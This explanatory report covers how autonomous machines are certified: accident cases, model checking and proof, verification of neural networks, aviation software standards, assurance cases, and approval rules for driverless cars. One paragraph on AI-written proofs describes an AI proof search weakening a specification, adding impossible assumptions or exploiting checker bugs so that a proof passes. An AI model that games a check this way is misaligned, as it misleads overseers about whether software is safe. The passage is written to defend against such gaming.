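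The two cases support the third step more clearly than any of the crashes do. The vacuum cleaners kept cleaning, and their owners would have had little reason to suspect anything if one worker had not shared the pictures and one intruder had kept quiet.

### Would a certifier have found the fault?

The faults were in quite different places. The last column of the table is a judgement of what a competent examiner could have found with the methods available at the time.

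| Case | Where the main fault lay | Outside examination beforehand | Would a good examiner have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Code, and a design without independent interlocks | Little attention to software | Perhaps not the bug, but probably the missing interlocks |
| 737 MAX | Specification and disclosure | FAA certification, with much of the work delegated to Boeing | Yes, with access to Boeing's test results |
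| Uber in Tempe | Specification and human oversight | No approval of the software | Very probably, with a simple track test |
| Cruise | Specification, then disclosure | State permits | Doubtful for the dragging |
| Roomba test units | Handling of the data | None that covered the leak | Only by following the data to other companies |
| Ecovacs X2 | Security | A private certificate | Probably some weaknesses, since outside researchers did |

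Coding errors played a smaller part in these accidents than one might expect. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors contributed to its accidents, whereas most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omitting a situation the system will meet. MCAS pushed the nose down in response to its sensor reading, as it was designed to, and Uber's car withheld emergency braking as its engineers had intended. An examiner who only compared the software with its detailed specification could have approved both systems.

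Broader requirements would have helped with the 737 MAX. Boeing's own design rules required MCAS to "not interfere with dive recovery", but it did interfere in both crashes. The examiner would have had to test the whole aircraft against that rule, with a faulty sensor and a pilot who did not know what was happening.

More rules would not necessarily have made these systems safer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that as systems become more complex, meeting every regulation does not ensure safety, because the regulations will not cover every situation. Leveson and Turner add that some companies may do less for safety if they feel following a standard fulfils their responsibilities. In most of these cases, the examiner would have done better to ask basic questions, such as what happens if a sensor is wrong, who is watching, and what else could stop the machine.

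### Hindsight and the accidents that never happened

It is much easier to find a warning after a crash than before one. The House committee's staff received an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the 737 MAX, and they knew which sensor and which piece of software to look for. The employee who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was right to ask, but Boeing's engineers must have raised many other questions that turned out not to matter. An examiner who pursued all of them equally might never have approved any aircraft. For the same reason, the table's judgements about what a good examiner would have found are probably too generous.

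Accidents rarely have a single cause. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. A better log entry, a correctly adjusted sensor or a different response from the crew might have prevented the crash without any change to certification, but none of these would have made MCAS safe for other airlines.

These cases were chosen because something went badly wrong, so they also cannot show how often delegated decisions fail, or whether certified systems fail less often than uncertified ones. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years, and thought that FAA certification had played a major part in this record. Better pilots, maintenance and air traffic control surely helped too, so the figure does not show how much certification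 contributed. But judging aircraft certification by the 737 MAX alone would give far too gloomy a picture of it.

The evidence is also uneven. Leveson and Turner point out that companies tend to keep quiet about serious engineering mistakes for fear of lawsuits and lost business, and that outsiders learn more when a government agency regulates the equipment. Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software remains incomplete. Regulated industries may therefore seem to have more than their share of failures simply because more of their failures are recorded.

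The largest gap in accident reports is the accidents that certification prevented. If an examiner makes a company add a second sensor and this prevents a crash, nobody writes a report about it. The Therac-20 is a rare case in which a safeguard's effect was visible, though the safeguard was an interlock and not a certificate. The only sign of the bug at the Chicago school was a series of blown fuses, and the school's physicist discovered what they meant only because he had heard about the deaths in Texas and investigated.

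## Mathematical proof: what it can establish about a system that decides

The Therac-25's fatal bug appeared only if an operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds, so a hospital could treat hundreds of patients before anyone triggered it. Formal verification can find such a fault without anyone triggering it, because it covers every sequence of events that can occur in a mathematical model of the system. However, the result applies only to that model and to the property that somebody chose to prove.

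### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot has to give way to cars coming from the right. It can be approaching a junction, stopped at the edge or crossing. At each step, its sensor reports either a car or a clear road, and the program uses the new report to choose what the robot does next:

- If the robot is approaching, it stops for a car and otherwise crosses.
- If it is stopped, it crosses at the next step.
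- If it is crossing, it goes on to approach the next junction.

Engineers can write the right-of-way rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

□(crossing → ¬car)

The box means "at every moment from now on", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore requires that the robot never cross while the sensor reports a car.

The robot and its sensor can be in six states. Each state has two possible successors, because the sensor may next report either a car or a clear road.

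| State | Robot | Sensor report | States that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approaching | Clear | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Approaching | Car | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | Stopped | Car | 4 or 5 |
| 4 | Crossing | Clear | 1 or 2 |
| 5 | Crossing | Car | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | Stopped | Clear | 4 or 5 |

A model checker is a program that explores such a table. It begins with the possible starting states, here 1 and 2, and follows every transition until it finds no new states. States 1 and 2 lead to 3 and 4, and state 3 leads to 5, which breaks the rule. The model checker then prints the path 1, 3, 5 as a counterexample, in which the robot approaches, stops for a car, and crosses in front of a second car close behind the first. The programmer had assumed that cars come one at a time, and a tester who assumed the same would miss the fault.

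The programmer fixes the program by making a stopped robot cross only when the latest report is clear. State 3 now leads to 3 or 4. The model checker starts from 1 and 2 again, finds only 3 and 4, and has nothing left to explore. The robot can never reach state 5, so the rule holds however long it runs and in whatever order the cars come.

A robot that never crossed would also obey the rule, much like the automated air traffic controller that grounds every aircraft. The engineer therefore needs a second requirement:

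□(stopped → ◇crossing)

The diamond means "now or at some later time", so the requirement is that a stopped robot eventually crosses. The corrected program fails this requirement, because in an endless stream of cars the robot stays in state 3 forever. The engineer might reasonably accept that and require only that the robot eventually crosses if gaps keep appearing in the traffic. The program meets this weaker requirement.

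Even then, the proof has gaps. The model treats crossing as a single step, so it leaves out cars that arrive while the robot is halfway across. In the model, "car" means that the sensor reports a car, so the proof doesn't cover cars the sensor misses. An engineer could add longer crossings and faulty sensors to the model, but only if they had thought of these problems.

### How proof differs from testing and monitoring

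Over 100 steps, the sensor can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences of reports, far more than anyone could test. The model checker covers them all by checking only six states, because different histories lead back to the same states. But each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so adding 20 could turn six states into more than six million. Engineers often have to simplify a model before a computer can check it.

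In theorem proving, a person writes a proof and a computer checks each step. For the robot, the proof could show that the rule holds at the start, when the robot isn't crossing, and that no step of the corrected program can break it, because the robot starts to cross only after a clear report. Such a proof can cover infinitely many states, such as every possible speed and distance. Fisher and colleagues note that theorem proving demands more expertise than the other methods, and that a failed proof doesn't come with a counterexample. But after a change to the program, the computer can recheck the old proof, and a person needs to help only where the change matters.

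A runtime monitor would compare the sensor reports with the robot's movements and apply the brakes if the robot began to cross in front of a car. The monitor works on the real machine in real traffic, including traffic nobody modelled. However, it checks only the current run, and as Fisher and colleagues point out, detecting a violation isn't enough where even one is unacceptable.

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Model checking appeared in 130 of them, runtime monitoring in 24 and theorem proving in 18. About 17% of the papers combined different methods, up from 13% in an earlier survey, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019). Combining methods makes sense because no single method suits every part of a robot.

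### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. In a car, the reactions layer makes the constant small adjustments that keep the car in its lane. The rules layer applies traffic law, such as staying on the correct side of the road. The principles layer deals with situations the rules don't fit, such as whether to cross the centre line to get round an obstacle.

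| Layer | Example in an aircraft | Suitable techniques | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Theorem proving about the control equations; runtime monitors | Speeds and positions vary continuously, so a model checker usually needs a coarse approximation |
| Rules | Rules of the Air | Model checking above all; also theorem proving, runtime monitors and automatic searches of the code for common errors | Rules written for people need interpretation |
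| Principles | Airmanship, the good judgement expected of a pilot | Model checking of programs with explicit goals and beliefs; runtime monitors that can veto an action | Somebody has to state the principles and their order of priority |

Proof suits the rules layer best, because rules are statements about what must and must not happen. In the principles layer, a proof can show that a program always puts people before property, if that is the stated priority, but not that the priority is right. The layers also depend on one another, so a proof that the rules layer always decides to brake when it should is of little use if the reactions layer brakes too gently.

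A car that learned to drive as a single neural network has no rules layer for a model checker to examine.

### An uncrewed aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, so they are an obvious test for software that replaces a pilot. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) started with three of these rules. One requires two aircraft approaching head-on to each turn right. Another requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome may be unable to obey both.

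In the logical version, the left-turn rule applies only when nothing is approaching. This is sensible, but the quoted wording doesn't specify which rule takes priority, so the formalisation had to include a choice. The third rule forbids taxiing without permission. The simple model of an aircraft's decisions satisfied all three formulas.

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a larger study published by Webster, Cameron and colleagues in 2014, checked a simulated aircraft's decision program against 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air and fifteen from interviews with experts about airmanship. The program decides when to taxi, take off, avoid another aircraft and land, while separate software plans routes and moves the controls. The decision program stores its information as explicit "beliefs", such as the current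 fuel level. The model checker ran the program itself, which avoids the risk that a separate model of it might be wrong.

One of the formulas covers three rules by requiring that the program eventually switch to emergency avoidance whenever it believes another aircraft is on a collision course. Webster and colleagues considered this enough because they assumed the other software would then steer the aircraft safely to the right. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a program that switched after the collision would also satisfy the formula. They suggest model checkers that can handle time limits as a next step.

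Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of other people, vehicles or structures, and checking it required a model with actual positions and speeds. The model covered one situation, in which another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height and never changes course. The model checker tested about a thousand sensor ranges, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, and the two aircraft never came closer than 500 feet.

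The researchers then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the model's aircraft changed direction instantly. When the researchers gave the aircraft a realistic rate of turn, the model's closest approach fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held. If the rule had required 1,000 feet, the manoeuvre would have passed in the first model but failed in the simulator.

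The most persuasive result is that the model checker found, in under six minutes, a bug that the simulated flights had missed. The program was supposed to delete each fuel reading after using it, but at one point it didn't. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. The simulated aircraft had always carried plenty of fuel, so nothing went wrong. After the programmers added the missing deletion, confirming that the error was gone took about two hours.

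The study assumed that the sensors were accurate and that the route planner and flight controls worked. It also covered only a small part of the Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes translating all the rules as impractical, although Webster and colleagues cite a master's thesis that translated sixty of them. They add that somebody would have to show that the model checker was reliable before a regulator could accept such results.

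### Whether proof improves real software

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program proofs would never deserve the trust people place in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result in their own work. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would read them closely enough to find the mistakes. The three also expected the specifications of real systems to be nearly as long and messy as the programs.

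"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that proofs about programs are too dull for people to read and check, and it angered other computer scientists. Edsger Dijkstra called an early version "a political pamphlet from the middle ages", and Leslie Lamport objected that whether a theorem follows from its axioms is not decided by a vote. The best answer to the argument about dullness is that a computer can check every step, so the proof doesn't have to interest anyone.

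The CompCert compiler shows how well mathematical proof can work. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and CompCert comes with a computer-checked proof that most of its translation preserves what the program does. Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other compilers or related tools by generating random programs and comparing the results. They reported bugs in every compiler they tested, 325 in all.

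Researchers who tested the CompCert compiler found six errors that produced wrong instructions, all in a part that its proof didn't cover, and a few less serious problems. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent testing the new version had turned up no wrong instructions. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's own blog, quotes the researchers' finding that CompCert lacked a type of bug they had found in every other compiler they tested.

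The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, provides similar evidence. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects, and work on the proof revealed another 144. In a later US military research programme, professional attackers were given control of one part of an uncrewed helicopter's computer, which ran seL4, but could not break into the rest.

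The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or roughly half a working day per line. It assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and it didn't cover secrets that leak through the time an operation takes. Researchers later showed that many ordinary processors leak information this way.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16:

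- Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server crashed if a request arrived in pieces, because its developers had assumed that a single read would always return the whole request.
- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could have made the tools accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in the specifications.

After more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues had found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Unverified systems commonly have such bugs, so the proofs had worked. The 16 bugs the team did find were concentrated in small components, typically a few hundred lines long, where verified code connects to everything else. A certifier with limited time should probably start there. The team also built a testing tool that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so proof can help testers decide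 where to look.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about a mathematical object, but not about how a physical machine will behave. This matters a good deal for a robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project involving a spacecraft that removes debris from orbit. The spacecraft has to find a suitable place to grip a drifting object, take hold without a collision and pull the object closer.

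After engineers had built a gripping system, researchers wrote 20 formal requirements for it, including where the gripper should touch the object and how hard it should squeeze. They verified parts of the design before running it and used runtime monitors in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. The proofs rule out errors in the logic, but engineers still have to test the proofs' assumptions on a physical machine.

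### Deciding what to prove

De Millo and colleagues had a stronger case about specifications. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is what people wanted. For that, people have to read the specification and argue about it, much as in the social process that the 1979 paper described. Specifications are often much shorter than the programs they describe, which helps.

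The first difficulty is that regulators write standards for people. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for tools to check. The engineering body IEEE, for example, recommends that the basis of a system's decision always be discoverable. An engineer can't prove that a system meets this recommendation without knowing who must be able to discover the basis, how quickly and in how much detail.

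Even the Rules of the Air, which are fairly concrete, rely on ideas such as likelihood and the other pilot's intentions. One rule requires an aircraft to leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". A person can judge whether a pilot took too long, but writing the rule as a formula requires a time limit or a definition of "possible".

Small mistakes in translating a requirement into logic can also change its meaning. The formula □(car → stopped) requires the robot to be stopped whenever a car is coming. With the box misplaced, the formula car → □stopped requires the robot to stay stopped forever if a car is coming at the start.

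Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, try to prevent such mistakes with templates. Engineers fill in the requirement in restricted English, and software turns it into formulas, sends them to suitable proof tools and adds the results to the robot's assurance case. They report that language models have had limited accuracy in translating ordinary English into temporal logic. Templates are safer, but an engineer still has to rewrite each requirement to fit one.

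A precise specification can also be wrong or incomplete. A proof that Boeing's MCAS software did what its designers intended would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. A proof would have helped only if the specification had included a property such as "one faulty sensor can never make the aircraft dive".

Trying to write such a property can be useful in itself. Model checkers can test whether requirements contradict one another before engineers build anything, and a counterexample may reveal a situation nobody had considered. But model checkers can't reveal a danger missing from both the model and the requirements. The danger of a pedestrian being trapped under Cruise's taxi was probably missing from both.

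### Neural networks and the meaning of "pedestrian"

Driverless cars use neural networks to recognise what their cameras see. A network consists of a great many simple calculations whose settings come from training on examples, not from a programmer's rules. It is hard to prove that such a network works, mainly because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of the brightness of millions of pixels.

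Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take one picture *x* and show that the network's answer stays the same for every picture *x*′ that differs from it by at most a small amount *ε* at each pixel:

if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*, then label(*x*′) = label(*x*).

A proof that small changes to a picture won't change the system's answer rules out some errors caused by slight noise or by an attacker who alters the picture. It doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it doesn't cover a new photograph of the same person taken from one step to the left.

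Proof can establish more when a network's inputs have a clear meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. The inputs are quantities such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so researchers can state sensible requirements, for instance that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing in.

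By 2025, the tools in an annual competition for neural-network verification could handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. But they still mostly checked local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular picture don't change how the network classifies it. Faster tools could help with larger networks, but they wouldn't supply the missing definition of a pedestrian, which is needed to prove that a network recognizes one.

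Azaiez and colleagues found that 31 of their 181 papers applied formal methods to a robot with at least one component of this kind, with no more than about six such papers in any year. Farrell and colleagues describe a more recent example, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. Researchers verified properties of the networks that interpret its sonar images and some aspects of how the whole vehicle behaves, but they also relied on simulation and runtime monitoring. The 2026 report still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unsolved problem.

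The Tempe crash shows why perception matters. Even if engineers had correctly proved that Uber's car would brake for everything it labelled a pedestrian in its path, the car would still have hit Elaine Herzberg, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by proving less about the network and more about the system around it. For instance, they might prove that a simple backup stops the car whenever a radar detects a solid object within braking distance, however the network classifies it. "A solid object 20 metres ahead" is much easier to specify than "a pedestrian". Such a proof could justify some of the initial confidence that an assessor needs for conservative Bayesian inference. The proof still depends on the radar, and a backup that brakes for every plastic bag would be unpopular and possibly dangerous.

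### Proofs written by AI

The effort that proofs require has largely confined them to small, critical programs, but AI is now reducing that effort. By late 2026, AI systems were writing long computer-checked proofs, including proofs of research mathematics, and the same skills apply to proofs about software.

Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. The success rate was 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which leaves more of the proof to the writer. On an older set of Dafny tasks that required only the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results show that AI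 can do much of the work that used to require a specialist, and models have improved considerably since. Most of the programs were far smaller than an operating system, however, so the results don't show how much work it would take to verify all the software in a car.

An AI system's proof can be useful even if the system isn't trustworthy, because the proof checker rejects an invalid step whether a person or an AI wrote it. This is a big advantage over asking an AI to review code and report whether it looks safe, since its opinion could be wrong.

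Proofs that took less work to produce would also help with software updates, which make a car's earlier driving record weaker evidence of its safety. If an AI can repair the old proofs overnight, the maker can at least show that the new version still has every property it proved before. This might have helped with Waymo's update of August 2025, after which its cars began passing stopped school buses, but only if engineers had already specified the right behaviour around buses and the fault lay in software they could model.

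The proof checker and the specification need more protection when an AI searches for anything the checker will accept. A system that can edit the specification might weaken it until the proof succeeds, or add an assumption that can never be true, from which any conclusion follows. The bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in verification tools would also matter more, because an automated search could find one by chance and exploit it. An examiner should therefore fix the specification in advance, list every assumption and run the final proof through a checker the AI can't alter.

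AI can also help write specifications, by proposing requirements or pointing out cases that the existing ones miss. But someone still has to decide which rule an aircraft should obey when two conflict, or how long a robot may block a pavement while it waits for a gap in the traffic. These decisions determine how much risk and inconvenience other people should bear. A manufacturer that makes them alone can choose to prove only the properties its product already has.

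## How autonomous systems are approved today, and what is known of the results

If manufacturers shouldn't decide alone what to prove, somebody else has to decide what evidence is enough. Authorities have done this in quite different ways:

| System | Main evidence before use | Who checks it | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | Records showing that the developers followed a process standard | An aviation authority, which delegates some of the work | The authority can order changes or ground the aircraft |
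| Driverless vehicles in the EU | Tests in set scenarios and on roads | A national vehicle authority | Monitoring on the road |
| Driverless vehicles in Britain (draft rules) | Compliance with safety principles | The government | Monitoring and further assessment |
| Cars in the United States | The maker's own declaration | Nobody outside the company, unless a state requires a permit | Federal investigations and recalls |

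These arrangements cover different products, so their results don't show directly which works best.

### Aircraft software and DO-178C

American, European and Canadian authorities approve the software in commercial aircraft mainly under DO-178C, a standard that came into use in 2012 and is still the current version. FAA guidance accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software complies with the agency's rules.

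Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers have to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
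| C | Much more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check here is done by someone who didn't write the work. The checker can be a colleague, although the authority also reviews the project at several stages. The level depends on an analysis that can be wrong. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX, for example, wrongly assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS malfunction within seconds.

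Many of the objectives concern tracing. Developers have to link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and link every line of code back to a requirement. This exposes missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. Tracing suits programs that people write line by line, but a neural network has a great many parameters set in training, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves.

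For the most critical software, developers must also show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, only if the pilot has selected it, the left landing gear is compressed and the right gear is compressed. These three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions are true and the program should allow reverse thrust. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the program should block it.

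A program can pass all four tests and still cause a crash. In 1993, an Airbus A320 with a similar rule landed at Warsaw in heavy wind. It slid on a layer of water for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, then overran the runway and crashed fatally into an embankment. According to the National Research Council, the software met its specification. Its designers had assumed that both landing gears are always compressed when an aircraft is on the ground.

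A company that has met all 71 objectives of DO-178C has mainly shown that its program does what the specification requires. The standard isn't meant to catch mistakes in the specification by itself, and authorities also require a safety analysis of the whole aircraft.

### The case for explicit claims and direct evidence

The National Research Council's committee doubted in 2007 that following a process could prove software dependable. A factory that makes thousands of identical parts can test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Software companies rarely make the same thing twice, so the quality of one program is little guide to the quality of the next. The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but thought the link too weak to count as evidence about a particular program. It warned that standards like DO-178 could encourage companies to follow the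 rules and then declare their software dependable without showing directly that it is.

Jackson makes the same argument in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009). He writes that the tests of individual conditions are extremely expensive and that studies had not yet confirmed their benefits. He also describes a radiation machine in Panama that the US Food and Drug Administration had certified, but that caused fatal overdoses in 2001, much as the Therac-25 had about 15 years earlier.

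Defenders of process standards can cite the very low rate of airliner crashes, although nobody knows how much the software standard contributes. The committee's argument shows only that a good process doesn't prove that software is safe. The committee still wanted to keep some process records, for example to show that the software in service is the version engineers tested.

The committee instead proposed requiring companies to state exactly what their system will do, how reliably and under what conditions, and to support that claim with evidence about the product. The required reliability can differ greatly between two failures of the same device. In the committee's example, a railway might tolerate a signal wrongly showing "stop" once in 10,000 hours, because this only delays trains, but wrongly showing "go" only once in 100 million hours.

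The approach lets developers choose their methods, including proof. But the committee expected that some companies would have to simplify their systems to make a convincing case, and that some systems could not be built to a high enough standard with the technology of the time.

### How an assurance case works

An assurance case sets out the claim, the argument and the evidence so that an outsider can check them. Suppose a company wants approval for the delivery robot that gives way to cars at junctions. It could build the case in five steps:

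1. It states the claim. At the 40 junctions on its map, in daylight and dry weather, the robot will move into the path of an approaching car less than once in 1,000 times.
2. It lists its assumptions, such as that no car travels faster than 50 km/h.
3. It divides the claim into smaller claims that together imply it.
4. It attaches evidence to each one.
5. It gives the case to an independent examiner, who looks for gaps.

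The third and fourth steps might produce this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor misses fewer than one in 1,000 cars within 60 metres | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss, which gives 95% confidence |
| The program starts to cross only when the sensor reports a clear road | A proof by a model checker |
| The robot clears the road before a car more than 60 metres away can reach it | The robot takes 4 seconds to cross, and a car at 50 km/h takes 4.3 seconds to cover 60 metres |

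The robot could still be dangerous even if all of this evidence were correct. A car at 60 km/h covers 60 metres in 3.6 seconds, so it would reach the robot before the robot finished crossing. An examiner who measured the traffic might find that many drivers go that fast. The company could then fit a sensor with a range of 80 metres, which would give the robot 4.8 seconds. The examiner might also object that the claim itself is too weak, because a robot that meets 100 cars a day could miss one every ten days and still satisfy it.

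Jackson writes that a good case leaves no gaps for the certifier to fill, and that checking it should take much less effort than building it. The National Research Council's committee thought that, as a rule of thumb, a review should cost no more than a tenth as much as the case. This makes outside review cheaper, but the reviewer then depends on the company to present its evidence clearly and completely.

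### Keeping the case up to date

A case can go out of date even if the software stays the same. The committee gives the example of a protection system that is allowed to fail once in every 1,000 demands, in a plant where engineers expect at most ten demands a year. That allows one failure a century. If the plant turns out to make 200 demands a year, the same system could fail every five years. The committee would want the system taken out of service, or other protection added, until somebody had re-examined the case.

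After an update, the committee would treat the software as a new system, because a small change can affect parts of the program that nobody edited. The company should check whether each piece of evidence still holds, replace any that doesn't, and run all the tests again. Ideally, most of the case will still be valid.

Doing this by hand for monthly updates would be slow. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of the work. Its example is a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one.

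Each claim in the delivery robot's assurance case would link to the proof or data that supports it. Monitors would check the assumptions while the robot runs. If an assumption failed, or confidence in a claim fell below a set level such as 95%, the claim would reopen for review. After an update, engineers would follow the links to sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide which to re-examine first. For example, if a monitor recorded a car at 60 km/h, the claim about clearing the road would reopen, but the other two would not.

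So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first part, a tool that rewrites the argument when the results from one of their two verification programs change. The stages for monitoring and updates have been designed but not built, so it is too early to say how much work they would save.

### Approving driverless vehicles

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 lets national authorities grant type approval for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The vehicles may operate only in certain settings, such as predefined areas and routes. Member states keep the right to regulate these vehicles in traffic and don't have to designate any areas or routes for them, so a company could have an approved vehicle but nowhere to use it.

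*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the regulation deals with software whose behaviour nobody can fully check in a laboratory. The regulation limits where the vehicle may drive and bases approval on how the whole vehicle behaves in test scenarios, rather than on how each component works. It also moves much of the testing onto public roads and keeps vehicles under monitoring after sale. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about these vehicles, and that the public become subjects in an experiment that continues after they go on sale.

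The statistics of rare failures support him, because no practical test before launch can show that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do. Any country that allows driverless cars is therefore running something like an experiment, although authorities can still choose how large it is at the start, what companies must report and when to stop it. Eriksson's study analyses the regulation but doesn't measure whether European approval prevents injuries, and there is little European experience to measure. *Autonomous vehicles*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes use in the EU as still generally limited to Level 3, where a person has to be available to take over.

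UN members have also agreed on approval rules for autonomous cars. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, a German trade-press report from July 2026, summarises the standard as "at least as safe as a human" and describes the driving skills required as modest. The standard doesn't specify which human driver is meant. The average for human drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could match it and still drive worse than most people do on most days.

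Britain has chosen a more demanding comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2026 the government consulted on a draft Statement of Safety Principles, including obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. The association's members would have to meet the rules, so they have an interest in knowing what will count as a pass. Examiners need to know this too, since two of them could easily disagree about whether a car "behaves predictably".

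American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator checks them once they are in use, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. States can also require permits, as California does for driverless cars. The best-documented safety record for driverless cars, Waymo's, therefore comes from a country with fairly light rules before sale. This counts in favour of the American system, but one careful company's record doesn't show how the system deals with a careless one. Recalls also have limits, since Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the company changed their software to prevent this.

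### The dispute over Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer, brake and accelerate. The driver must watch the road at all times, so it isn't an autonomous system as defined earlier. But the argument over its approval shows in unusual detail how an authority judges driving software before sale, and why other authorities may not accept its decision.

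RDW approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026. EU rules allowed hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways, so Tesla applied for an exemption. Other member states may accept the Dutch approval. According to Popa, five had done so by September without running their own tests. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* explains that approval for the whole EU needs the votes of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population.

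RDW has a serious case for approving Tesla's system. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that it examined the system for more than 18 months and carried out over 1,000 test runs, on tracks and public roads and in extreme weather. Its specialists checked how Tesla had collected its data and reviewed the company's statistics. Sensors monitor whether drivers are looking at the road and have their hands free to take the wheel, and the system locks out drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Tesla must report on safety every month instead of every year. RDW also points out that European cars run different software from American ones, so American crashes can't simply be counted against the European version.

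Some other regulators were impressed. Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* quotes a Danish official who thought the cars performed "very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour. Finland's transport agency said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, but doubted whether drivers could safely take back control after a sudden mistake.

The main objection is that the public can't see the evidence. RDW first said the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems" and two months later that it was "at least as safe", but according to Reuters it published no data to support either claim. RDW said details of its tests would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why the test details couldn't be public.

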